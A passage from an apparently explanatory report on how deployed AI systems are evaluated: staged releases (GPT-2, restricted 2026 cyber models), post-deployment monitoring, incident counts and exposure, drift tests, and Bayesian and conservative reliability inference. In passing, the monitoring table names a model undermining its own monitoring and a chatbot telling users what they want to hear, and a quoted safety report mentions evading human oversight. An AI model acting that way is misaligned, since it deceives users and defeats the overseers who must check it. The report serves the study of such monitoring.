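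The opposite error, declaring a bad system safe, is usually worse in a release decision. Suppose a team will widen access after 300,000 uses without a failure, and restarts its count after every failure. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, each count has a 5% chance of reaching 300,000. Because the team can keep restarting, the system will eventually pass, after about 1.9 million uses on average. Restarting the count is legitimate if the team has fixed the fault, because the new count then measures a different system, but misleading if the fix did nothing.

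A running score lets the team continue a test after a failure instead of restarting it. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the team could compare that rate with one half as high. Each failure would halve the score, and each clean use would raise it slightly. With no failures, the score would reach 20 after about 600,000 uses, twice as many as the 3/n rule requires. Each failure would add about 140,000 uses to that total.

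These methods help only if the team decides what counts as failure before seeing the results. Xu, Bao and colleagues want every move to a new phase to have acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named people responsible for it and a procedure for going back. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want developers and clinicians to set numerical pass marks together, based on the risk of each application, and they warn against universal cutoffs.

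### Why chosen testers are not a random sample

The 3/n bound applies only to people like those who used the system. If 1 in 1,000 members of the public would try to use a model for a cyberattack and a tenth of them would succeed, there would be one successful attacker for every 10,000 users. If the developer admits only vetted security teams, there should be almost no attackers among them, so a million uses without a successful attack would be almost no evidence about the rate among the public.

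The choice of users for a limited release can also make a system look worse. Security teams, for example, often request attack code for legitimate reasons. A filter that wrongly blocks many of their requests may rarely affect anyone else, so their complaints would exaggerate how often it wrongly blocks ordinary users' requests.

Developers vet testers partly to limit who can do harm. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes giving defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access so that they can build defences before new threats arrive. Excluding attackers serves that purpose, but the developer needs to know what attackers would do in order to predict what will happen after a general release. Red-teamers can act as attackers and show what is possible, but not how often real people would try it.

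### GPT-2, 2019

The classic example of a staged release is GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that continues a given text. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Over the next nine months it published four versions, each with more parameters than the last.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version published |
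|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, then corrected its count.)

Meanwhile, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave research partners access to the larger versions. In November it reported seeing people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no strong evidence of misuse. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered the detector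 too unreliable to use alone.

The partners' work provided evidence about the model, some of it directly relevant to the final decision to publish the full version. The two largest versions differed little in credibility, which suggested that publishing the full one would add little risk from more credible output. But the partners got these results through private access to the larger versions, so OpenAI could have had them without publishing the smaller ones.

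OpenAI learned less from the public stages. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI couldn't see most of what they did or count the uses, which it needed to apply the 3/n rule. Each public version was also weaker than the next, so a summer with little sign of misuse of the smaller versions was limited evidence about the full model. OpenAI also couldn't withdraw a version once people had copied it, so each gate controlled only the release of the next size.

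By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. After that, withholding OpenAI's own model of that size could do little to stop people from getting a similar one, though it still left some time for research on detection.

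### The restricted releases of 2026

In 2026, three developers restricted models because of their cybersecurity capabilities. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the first case, Claude Mythos Preview, with GPT-2. He argues that OpenAI held GPT-2 back as a general precaution, without knowing what the model could do, whereas releasing Claude Mythos Preview widely would have given attackers working exploits for every major operating system and browser.

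| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside users | About 50 organisations, early April | A limited set of organisations, 3 September | Vetted cyber defenders, 30 September |
| First widening | About 150 more organisations, 2 June | Business and Pro customers, 4 September | Paying developers and subscribers, 13 October |
| Time between | About eight weeks | About a day | 13 days |
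| Still restricted after that | Access for the general public | Advanced cybersecurity work | A version with looser cyber limits |

Anthropic's first partners for Claude Mythos preview included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. They used the model in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the restricted release to the large increase in capabilities and planned to use its findings to guide the release of later models. The Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, according to a passage from the card quoted in a reader's comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. Outsiders therefore can't look to that policy for the conditions for lifting the restriction.

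Google first released Argon through the Fairwind Program, when thousands of its own employees were already using the model. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before widening access. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* quotes Tulsee Doshi, who leads the product, telling CNBC that starting this way gave Google more confidence and gave defenders a model trained for cyber defence as soon as possible.

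Google had grounds for caution. According to its safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in his review *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for helping with major cyberattacks and biological harm, or for evading human oversight.

### What did the early users find?

Showing that early users found problems during a limited release takes more specific evidence than showing that they found the model valuable. The evidence would have to identify a fault in the system itself, show that those users found it, and show what the developer changed before widening access.

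Anthropic's headline result does not meet that test. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the software they scanned. daily.dev's *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the update, lists 2,000 bugs at Cloudflare and 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and 90.6% of the findings that went through independent triage were real.

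The triage result is the strongest of these figures because someone other than the developer checked it. The total of 10,000 is Anthropic's claim, and its partners may have used different standards for calling a flaw serious. Both figures show that the model is very good at finding flaws, which strengthens the case both for giving defenders access and for keeping attackers out. Neither shows how well safeguards would work if the public could use the model.

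During the limited release, partners found flaws faster than anyone could check, disclose and repair them, a problem that tests on the model alone would probably have missed. Jeff Williams of Contrast Security told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations*, that most organisations still repair software "at human speed". This matters when deciding whether to widen access, because each additional partner adds to the queue of repairs, and known flaws remain open to attack until someone fixes them.

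Google offers similar evidence. It credited early testing of Argon with finding a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Argon helped raise the number of code changes submitted through agents inside Google by more than 35%, while the number that engineers had to undo fell by nearly a third. These are Google's own figures, and they measure the model's usefulness.

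Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google used the limited period to test its safeguards further. If so, the restriction usefully gave Google time for laboratory work, but delaying the launch could have done the same. The further testing isn't evidence that early users found a fault. The model card states that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", wording that Mowshowitz did not find reassuring.

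Astra's first group of users had the model to themselves for one day, which could hardly have revealed rare faults. Even if they had used it 10,000 times without a fault, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 1 in 3,333 uses. The wider release was already decided, but the restriction on advanced cybersecurity work had no deadline, so that restriction is the better candidate for a real stage of evaluation.

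### Why did access widen?

Anthropic's stated reasons for admitting more partners were mostly about circumstances outside the model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) cites several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* reports that the new group came from sectors with few early partners, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

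Anthropic also expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. That forecast was a reason to help defenders quickly whatever the first 50 partners reported, so the June expansion is weak evidence that the first stage had gone well. Anthropic did make general access conditional on highly robust safeguards against misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) quotes the company describing these as "safeguards that we have yet to develop".

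Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular described the approach to SC Media as a rehearsal for general release, one controlled group at a time. Repeating a trial with a larger group reveals rarer faults. But each of these groups was made up of defenders who had met Anthropic's security requirements, so the trials left out the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam, another security firm, warned that adding partners also means there is more access to manage and more damage if the controls fail.

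Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme, CVP, in October and created three tiers. The tiers could make the comparison between groups more informative if Anthropic records the same events in each and counts the uses.

Google had announced that paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access first. On 13 October it added subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan, but not free users. The version with looser limits for security work stayed in Fairwind, which Google was extending to hundreds more vetted partners, according to CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities*. Paying customers are closer to the general public than vetted defenders are, and they use a version with the ordinary limits. Their use could therefore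 give Google its first substantial evidence of how well those limits work with people it did not choose.

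## What can be learned once a system is in general use?

General use shows how a system behaves with people its developer did not choose, and at a scale large enough for rare faults to appear. The evidence is plentiful but hard to interpret because, unlike a test, it does not come with correct answers, a known number of attempts or a definition of failure. Someone has to supply these, often after the system has been running for months.

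### What to monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) sorts post-deployment monitoring into six categories. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in spring 2025 with more than 250 participants.

| Category | Question | Example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Noticing when a model has become stale |
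| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Measuring downtime during particular kinds of task |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Tracking whether a chatbot tells users what they want to hear |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Checking whether a model tries to undermine its own monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system meet laws and other rules? | Finding people who adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material |
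| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Checking whether harm falls more heavily on some groups |

Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners find difficult, but did not measure how well companies monitor their systems. Participants lacked trusted standards in all six categories. They didn't know whether anyone had vetted the monitoring tools on sale, how to respond to an anomaly, or where to report bad model behaviour rather than an ordinary security flaw. Companies also share information poorly with each other. A developer whose model runs inside another firm's product may not know how people use it unless that firm tells them.

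Participants mostly wanted better methods for checking functionality, since they often had no correct answers to compare outputs with. They were less sure what to look for when checking compliance. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshops than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

### Six kinds of evidence

Usage logs cover more use than any other source, but they record only what happens inside the system. A log may show that someone asked about a drug dose and got an answer, but not whether that person was a nurse or a novelist, or whether anyone took the drug. Anthropic's researchers built Clio to find patterns across large numbers of conversations, but they could not be certain what users intended. Logs also miss some people entirely, such as staff who use a personal account instead of the office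 chatbot their employer monitors.

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies use automated graders, which make mistakes. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. If 1 reply in 1,000 is a failure, the grader flags about 1.09% of replies, and fewer than a tenth of those flags are correct. If failures then double, the flagged share rises only to 1.18%, a change that a company could easily miss if it doesn't correct for the grader's errors.

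User reports come from people who noticed a problem and took the trouble to report it. Someone who receives a wrong but plausible answer has no reason to complain. One workshop participant expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy ones to answer.

Incident databases collect failures that have become public, so they depend heavily on what the news covers. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) studied 480 cases from one of them, the AI Incident Database. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had brought 456 of the cases (95%) to light, and internal monitoring only 24. These figures can't show what share of their faults companies miss, because the database leaves out faults that never became public. It would show the same 95% if companies found 900 of 1,000 faults themselves and 5 of those became public, while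 outsiders found the other 100 and 95 of those became public.

Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial signs of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires in 87.5% of the internally detected cases and 5.3% of the others. Part of this gap results from their definition, because they used the method of detection as one of the signs.

Official databases can be uninformative too. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines adverse-event reports about AI devices in the database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many entries were missing, others were vague or misleading, and the reports contained nothing on the risks most specific to AI, such as training data from unrepresentative patients. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of AI devices had reported adverse events after reaching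 the market, a lower share than for other devices. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be reported less often, since a doctor who overlooks a tumour that the software also missed may never think to report the software. Recalls affected 5.8% of the AI devices, so some recalled devices had no reported adverse event.

Outside auditors are more independent, but they still have to choose a criterion, and that choice can decide the result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program used in American criminal justice to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in every group.

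Both can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those marked high-risk reoffend and 10% of those marked low-risk do. The program marks 60 people in the first group as high-risk and 20 in the second. A high-risk mark then means the same thing in both groups. Yet among the people who don't reoffend, the program wrongly marks 24 of 60 (40%) as high-risk in the first group and 8 of 80 (10%) in the second.

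Outcome studies compare what happens to people who rely on a system with what happens to people who don't. They come closest to measuring harm, but they take time and depend on the quality of the comparison. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with benchmarks for human drivers. The study's conclusions hold only if the benchmarks match the places, roads and conditions in which the Waymo cars drove. The distance is also far too short to compare deaths, because only about 0.08 deaths would be expected over it at the human rate.

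### Why counts need exposure

A count of incidents means little without the exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred. Suppose a company's chatbot draws 20 reports of harmful answers from 1 million conversations in its first month, and 40 from 4 million in its sixth. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate has halved, from 20 to 10 per million conversations. Chance alone would rarely produce such a fall, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, about 0.29 to 0.86, excludes 1.

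The company still can't conclude that the chatbot has improved, because reports are not incidents. Write N for the number of conversations, λ for the share that go wrong, and ρ for the chance that someone reports one that does. On average:

reports = N × λ × ρ

Dividing by N leaves λ × ρ, and nothing in the two monthly totals separates them. λ is also an average over different kinds of conversation, so it can fall because people ask different things. At least three explanations fit the same figures:

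| What changed | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot improved, and users reported every incident | 20 incidents, 20 reports | 40 incidents, 40 reports |
| Users reported a quarter of incidents instead of half | 40 incidents, 20 reports | 160 incidents, 40 reports |
| Medical questions, the only ones that go wrong, fell from 20% to 10% of use | 20 reports from 200,000 medical conversations | 40 reports from 400,000 medical conversations |

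In the second row, the chatbot is as harmful as before. Reporting could have fallen because the company moved the report button into a menu, or because the first users were enthusiasts who were more willing to file reports. A news story about the chatbot could increase reporting and make a steady failure rate look like a sharp rise.

A second way of finding incidents would let the company estimate ρ. Suppose its automated monitor finds 16 incidents in month 1, and users also reported 8 of them. That suggests users report about half of all incidents, so the 20 user reports represent about 40 incidents. In month 6 the monitor finds 64, of which users reported 16, or a quarter, so the 40 user reports represent about 160 incidents. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method assumes that the two sources find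 incidents independently. If both mostly catch blatant failures, the estimated total will be too low.

### Recording exposure from the first day

To test the third explanation, the company needs to know how many medical conversations it handled in month 1. Suppose it deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days to protect users' privacy and keeps only those that people reported. By month 6 it has full files on all 20 early incidents, because someone investigated them, but no record of the 200,000 medical conversations they came from. A company will have that total only if it decides in advance to count uneventful conversations as well.

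Lin and colleagues make this argument for deployed AI in general. Information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. They therefore want developers and regulators to decide before deployment which claims they will later need to support, and to keep the records those claims require. The chatbot company could test the third explanation with a daily count of conversations by subject, which it could keep after deleting the text. It would also need to log each change to the model, the filters and the report button.

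California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and every disengagement, meaning each time the human driver took over or the automation switched off. Readers have used the figures to rank companies, although the state's motor vehicle department didn't design them for that. One company may test on empty suburban roads and another in city traffic, and the reports left out testing on private roads and outside California. A lower disengagement rate can therefore result from a better car or an easier route.

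A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes, but the data lack a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Several reports may describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they can find out. A company whose cars transmit data automatically will probably learn of more crashes than a company that waits for owners to call.

Lin and colleagues argue from one industry and present no new measurements. They don't say how much of this information companies fail to keep. But their reasoning doesn't depend on cars, and the chatbot example clearly shows the harm of ignoring it.

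### Changed inputs and worse performance

Even a well-kept log may not include the correct answers, so many teams watch for changes in a system's inputs instead. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that changed inputs and worse performance need separate tests. Their paper covers predictive models, such as diagnostic programs, but not generative ones. Citing a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, they report that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. That review looked for gaps in reporting, so some makers may have plans that their public documents don't mention.

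The first test asks whether the inputs still follow the pattern they had before release. With p₀ for the distribution of inputs then and p₁ for the distribution now, the hypothesis to reject is:

p₀ = p₁

The second asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount. With M₀ and M₁ for a measure such as accuracy before and after release, and τ for the largest acceptable fall, the hypothesis to reject is:

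M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

A system's inputs can change without changing how those inputs relate to outcomes, and the reverse can also happen. A hospital may buy a scanner that produces brighter images, which changes every input, and the program may still read them as well as before. Or a new treatment guideline may change what happens to patients whose records look the same as before, making the program's predictions wrong. Statisticians call this second kind of change concept drift, and no test of the inputs alone can detect it.

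Teams often treat changes in a system's inputs as a sign that its performance has dropped, although *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the correlation between the two as weak. Input changes are an even less reliable sign at scale, because with millions of cases even a trivial change is statistically significant. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that methods for detecting input changes raise false alarms when a change is harmless. It proposes a method based on disagreement between models, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers but works only under certain assumptions about how the data have changed.

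### Testing with few correct answers

Unlike the test for changed inputs, the performance test needs labels, which are the correct answers for the cases being checked. Getting a label may require a biopsy or months of waiting. Suppose a program was right in 90% of cases before release and a hospital tolerates a fall of up to 5 percentage points. Doctors then establish the correct answer for 50 random cases and find that the program got 40 right, or 80%. If its true accuracy were 85%, it would get 40 or fewer right about 21% of the time, so the hospital can't rule out an acceptable fall. With 160 right out of 200, the corresponding chance drops to about 3%.

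Dolin and colleagues suggest several ways to manage with fewer labels. A hospital can use an early result in place of a late one, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. It can also label the most informative cases first, or check results in stages under stopping rules. Each method has drawbacks. For example, an early result may stop predicting the late one, and if doctors label only the cases where the program's confidence is lowest, its measured error rate will be too high unless the analysis corrects for that choice.

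A random sample of labels can also hide harm to a small group. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for 5% of patients, overall accuracy drops by only 1.5 points, well within the hospital's tolerance. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the groups in which performance has fallen most, though they consider how to do this with few labels an unsolved problem.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many automated ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

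failure rate = grader's rate on all cases + (humans' rate − grader's rate) on the checked cases

Suppose a grader marks 8% of 100,000 conversations as failures. People check a separate random sample of 500 and mark 30 as failures (6%), while the grader marks 45 of the same 500 (9%). The grader overstates the failure rate by 3 points on this sample, and subtracting that from 8% gives a corrected estimate of 5%. If the people and the grader disagree on 19 of the 500, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.87 points, compared with 1.06 from the human labels alone. Without the grader, people would have had to check about 750 conversations to get the same standard error.

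A poor grader adds noise to this estimate but doesn't bias it, because the team measures the grader's errors on the checked sample. Zhang and colleagues' method lets the team give a poor grader less weight. The checked cases must be a random sample, so conversations that users reported can't serve as the sample.

The method raises an alarm when the average failure rate since release is clearly above the original rate plus a tolerance, and it limits the chance of a false alarm however often the team checks. Zhang and colleagues found that it detected harmful changes sooner and more accurately than existing methods, on tasks that included monitoring a language model. But because the average starts from the first day, a long period of good performance can delay the alarm. Suppose a system fails 5% of the time for 50 weeks and 15% of the time after that, and the tolerance is 2 percentage points.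 Even with perfect measurement, the average doesn't exceed 7% until the 13th week at the higher rate. A team could restart the average every few months, but it would then have to divide the allowed chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

### Who can see the logs?

Most of these methods require the logs, which usually only the developer or operator has. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, a company's own teams can examine everything, including the training data. Regulators and trusted third parties typically see documents and perhaps some logs. Academics, journalists and users can only try inputs and look at outputs. Outsiders can therefore show that a fault exists but can seldom show how often it occurs.

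Privacy is a real obstacle to sharing logs, though it can also be a convenient excuse. Rao and colleagues point out that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that the company may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Removing names isn't always enough, since the times and details of someone's activity can identify them.

Lin and colleagues describe the result as a tension between access and independence. The organisation with the best evidence also defines what counts as a failure, picks the comparison and has an interest in the answer. They don't want to exclude that organisation, because for many systems nobody else could do a serious evaluation. They propose that operators disclose how they collected and analysed their data, and that outsiders repeat the analysis, audit it or get controlled access. Under controlled access,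 for example, researchers could send the operator a calculation to run on its logs and receive only the totals.

Companies have published patterns of use instead of conversations, in Clio and in a large study of how people use ChatGPT. These give outsiders a view of real use they would not otherwise have. But users are easier to identify when the categories are narrow, and a fault that affects 20 people may not be visible in a broad category. The company also chooses the categories. Public collections such as WildChat avoid that problem, but forecasts based on them were less accurate than those based on OpenAI's private data. The four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November have closer access, though their announced assignments don't cover customers' conversations.

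Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so there may be no central log of their use to share. Participants in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Developers of these models have to learn about general use largely as outsiders do, from incident reports and published research.

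## How are results from before and after release combined?

By the time a system is in general use, its developer may have several estimates of the same failure rate: a forecast from tests, a count from the limited release and a count from the logs. Bayesian updating combines them. It starts with a probability distribution over the possible rates, the prior, and revises it using new evidence to give the posterior. The posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide how much weight to give the earlier evidence.

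### Updating a forecast

Suppose a developer forecasts that a chatbot will give harmful advice 10 times per 100,000 uses, and trusts this forecast as much as a record of 40,000 real uses. At the forecast rate, such a record would contain 4 events. The developer can express both the forecast and the trust in it as a gamma distribution, a standard curve for unknown rates, with a "shape" of 4 and a "rate" of 0.4. The shape acts as a count of events, and the rate acts as the exposure in units of 100,000 uses. The distribution's average is 4/0.4 = 10, and 95% of its probability lies between 2.7 and 21.9.

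A limited release then produces 12 events in 50,000 uses, a raw rate of 24 per 100,000. To update the distribution, the developer adds the events to the shape and the exposure to the rate:

combined estimate = (4 + 12) / (0.4 + 0.5) = 16 / 0.9 ≈ 17.8 per 100,000

The 95% range is now 10.2 to 27.5. The estimate is closer to the limited release's 24 than to the forecast's 10 because the limited release had slightly more exposure than the forecast is counted as having. If general use then adds 150 events in a million uses, the estimate becomes 166/10.9, or about 15.2. The forecast hardly matters by then, since the estimate without it would be 15.4.

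The developer may decide that a forecast from a simulation deserves only half as much weight. Halving the shape and the rate keeps the forecast at 10 but makes it easier for new evidence to move:

combined estimate = (2 + 12) / (0.2 + 0.5) = 14 / 0.7 = 20 per 100,000

Drug researchers face the same question when they reuse data from earlier trials. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance, includes this "borrowing" among its examples.

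The choice of weight can decide whether a system passes a gate. The chance that the true rate exceeds 20 is about 29% with full weight on the forecast and about 46% with half weight. A developer that chooses the weight after seeing the 12 events can pick one that gives the result it wants, so it should fix the weight before the limited release begins.

### Setting the weight from past errors

The accuracy of a developer's earlier forecasts is the best guide to how much weight the next one deserves. If those forecasts were consistently 30% too low, the developer should correct the new one before weighting it. Zhao and colleagues made a similar correction to several models that predicted how far Waymo's cars would drive before the next disengagement, using 51 months of road tests with 528 disengagements. For each past prediction, they noted the probability the model had given to a disengagement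 coming at least as early as the real one. In a well-calibrated model, a tenth of these values would be below 10% and half below 50%. Most of the models were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model based on its past predictions removed much of this bias in most of them and brought their predictions closer together.

Once the developer has corrected any consistent bias in its forecasts, the size of the remaining errors determines how much weight a forecast gets. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour had a median error of a factor of 1.5. A gamma distribution with a shape of 3 puts half its probability within that factor of its average, so a forecast with this typical error counts as about 3 observed events. At the chatbot's forecast rate of 10 events per 100,000 uses, 3 events correspond to 30,000 uses. Adding the results from real use gives 15 events in 80,000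 uses, or about 18.8 per 100,000. If the forecast had been 1 per 100,000, the same 3 events would have corresponded to 300,000 uses. The rarer the event, the more real use it therefore takes to outweigh a forecast with the same percentage error.

A median error does not show how large the worst errors are. OpenAI's largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, which would be practically impossible under a gamma distribution with a shape of 3. Suppose the limited release had produced 100 events instead of 12, a raw rate of 200. The forecast would clearly have failed, but it would still pull the combined estimate down to 103/0.8, or about 129, more than a third below the raw rate.

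The developer can prevent this by dividing the prior into two parts. The first part might put 90% of the probability on the forecast with its normal weight of 3 events. The second would put 10% on the possibility that the forecast is nearly worthless, with the same average but a weight of half an event. New evidence then changes the division as well as the estimates. With 12 events, the estimate is 19.1, close to the earlier 18.8. With 100 events, almost all the probability moves to the second part, and the estimate rises to about 183.

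### Using the worst defensible prior

By using the gamma distribution, the developer also makes claims it can't support. With a shape of 4 and a rate of 0.4, the distribution puts the probability that the true rate is above 50 per 100,000 at about 3 in a million. No record of past forecasts could justify such a precise number. When events are common, the data soon correct a bad prior, but after a few thousand uses without a rare event, the conclusion may depend mostly on details of the prior like this one.

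*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference in response to this problem in safety-critical software. The assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs leads to the least favourable conclusion.

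Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. Their assessor has confidence θ that the rate of fatal accidents per mile is no higher than a target ε, and is certain that it is above some tiny floor, since a tyre can always burst. The question is how confident the assessor can be that the rate is no higher than p, a less demanding level than the target. After n miles without a death, the answer is:

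confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula comes from a prior with only two possible rates. It puts probability θ at ε, the highest rate that the first belief allows. It puts the remaining probability just above p, because an unsafe car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one when it is only slightly too dangerous. Every other prior that fits the assessor's beliefs gives at least as much confidence.

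In their example, p is the death rate per mile for human drivers and ε is a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% confident that the target is met starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, means multiplying those odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs the odds to increase by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

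The same formula works for a chatbot. Suppose the target was at most one severe failure in 10 million uses, and assessors want 95% confidence that the chatbot fails severely at most once in 100,000 uses. The 3/n rule requires 300,000 uses without a severe failure. The formula requires about 75,000 if assessors had 90% prior confidence that the chatbot met the target, about 297,000 if they had 50%, and about 519,000 if they had 10%. It therefore reduces testing only when prior confidence is at least about 50%.

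Failures greatly increase the amount of evidence required under this method. By the same theorem, one death would raise the car's requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. Under the least favourable prior, a good car is now one at the floor, which Zhao and Salako's team set at one death per thousand trillion miles. A death in such a car would be extremely unlikely, so it is strong evidence that the car is not a good one. The size of the increase depends on the floor, which few assessors could estimate well.

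The prior confidence θ is still a judgement. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Filters on a language model are often trained networks themselves, so 90% confidence in them before release would be hard to defend.

The method also requires care when test results may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for the possibility that one failure makes the next more likely. They find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, a long run without failures can eventually reduce that confidence. This can happen because an unreliable system whose failures come in long clusters can also run for a long time without failing, as long as no cluster has begun. A developer that tests a chatbot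 on thousands of similar prompts may have the same problem, because the successful results may all reflect one favourable condition.

An assessor also cannot reuse one pessimistic prior for every question. Zhao and Salako's team show that the least favourable prior for judging whether the rate is below p can give an overly optimistic estimate of the expected rate.

### Confidence bootstrapping

A developer widening access often needs to know only whether a serious failure is likely before the next gate, rather than the long-run failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use conservative inference to answer this question. Operation starts on a small scale, and each period without a mishap justifies a larger amount of further operation.

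Their simplest version starts from the probability that the system has no fault capable of causing a mishap. Once it has operated safely for some time, the method gives a confidence horizon, the amount of further operation during which a mishap remains acceptably unlikely. The horizon is a multiple of the past operation, and the multiple depends on the prior confidence:

| Further operation, as a multiple of past safe operation | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
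|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

Suppose a developer is 92% confident that a chatbot has no fault that could cause a particular kind of disaster. The developer gives 1,000 people access for four weeks, and nothing goes wrong. These 4,000 user-weeks justify another 20,000, or two weeks with 10,000 users. If nothing goes wrong in those either, the total of 24,000 justifies another 120,000, or about eight days with 100,000 users.

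Each step may carry a risk of up to 5%, but the total can't exceed 8%, because the developer started out 92% sure that the fault doesn't exist. As the bottom row of the table shows, a developer who wants to rely on a system for a hundred times as long as it has already run must have been about 95% confident at the start, so the safe operation has added almost nothing to that confidence.

The method can help a developer choose how fast to expand. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for 24 months. With the multiple of 5, this would justify ten more years at the same fleet size. If the company starts adding 10 vehicles a month, that period drops to 10 months, because the larger fleet uses up the justified operation faster. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never drops below 15.4 months.

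These results depend on several assumptions:

- There is a real chance that the system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled places, such as a factory, but not for complex systems based on machine learning. For those, an assessor could instead believe that the mishap rate is below a tiny bound, but the simple multiples then hold only while the risk at that bound remains negligible.
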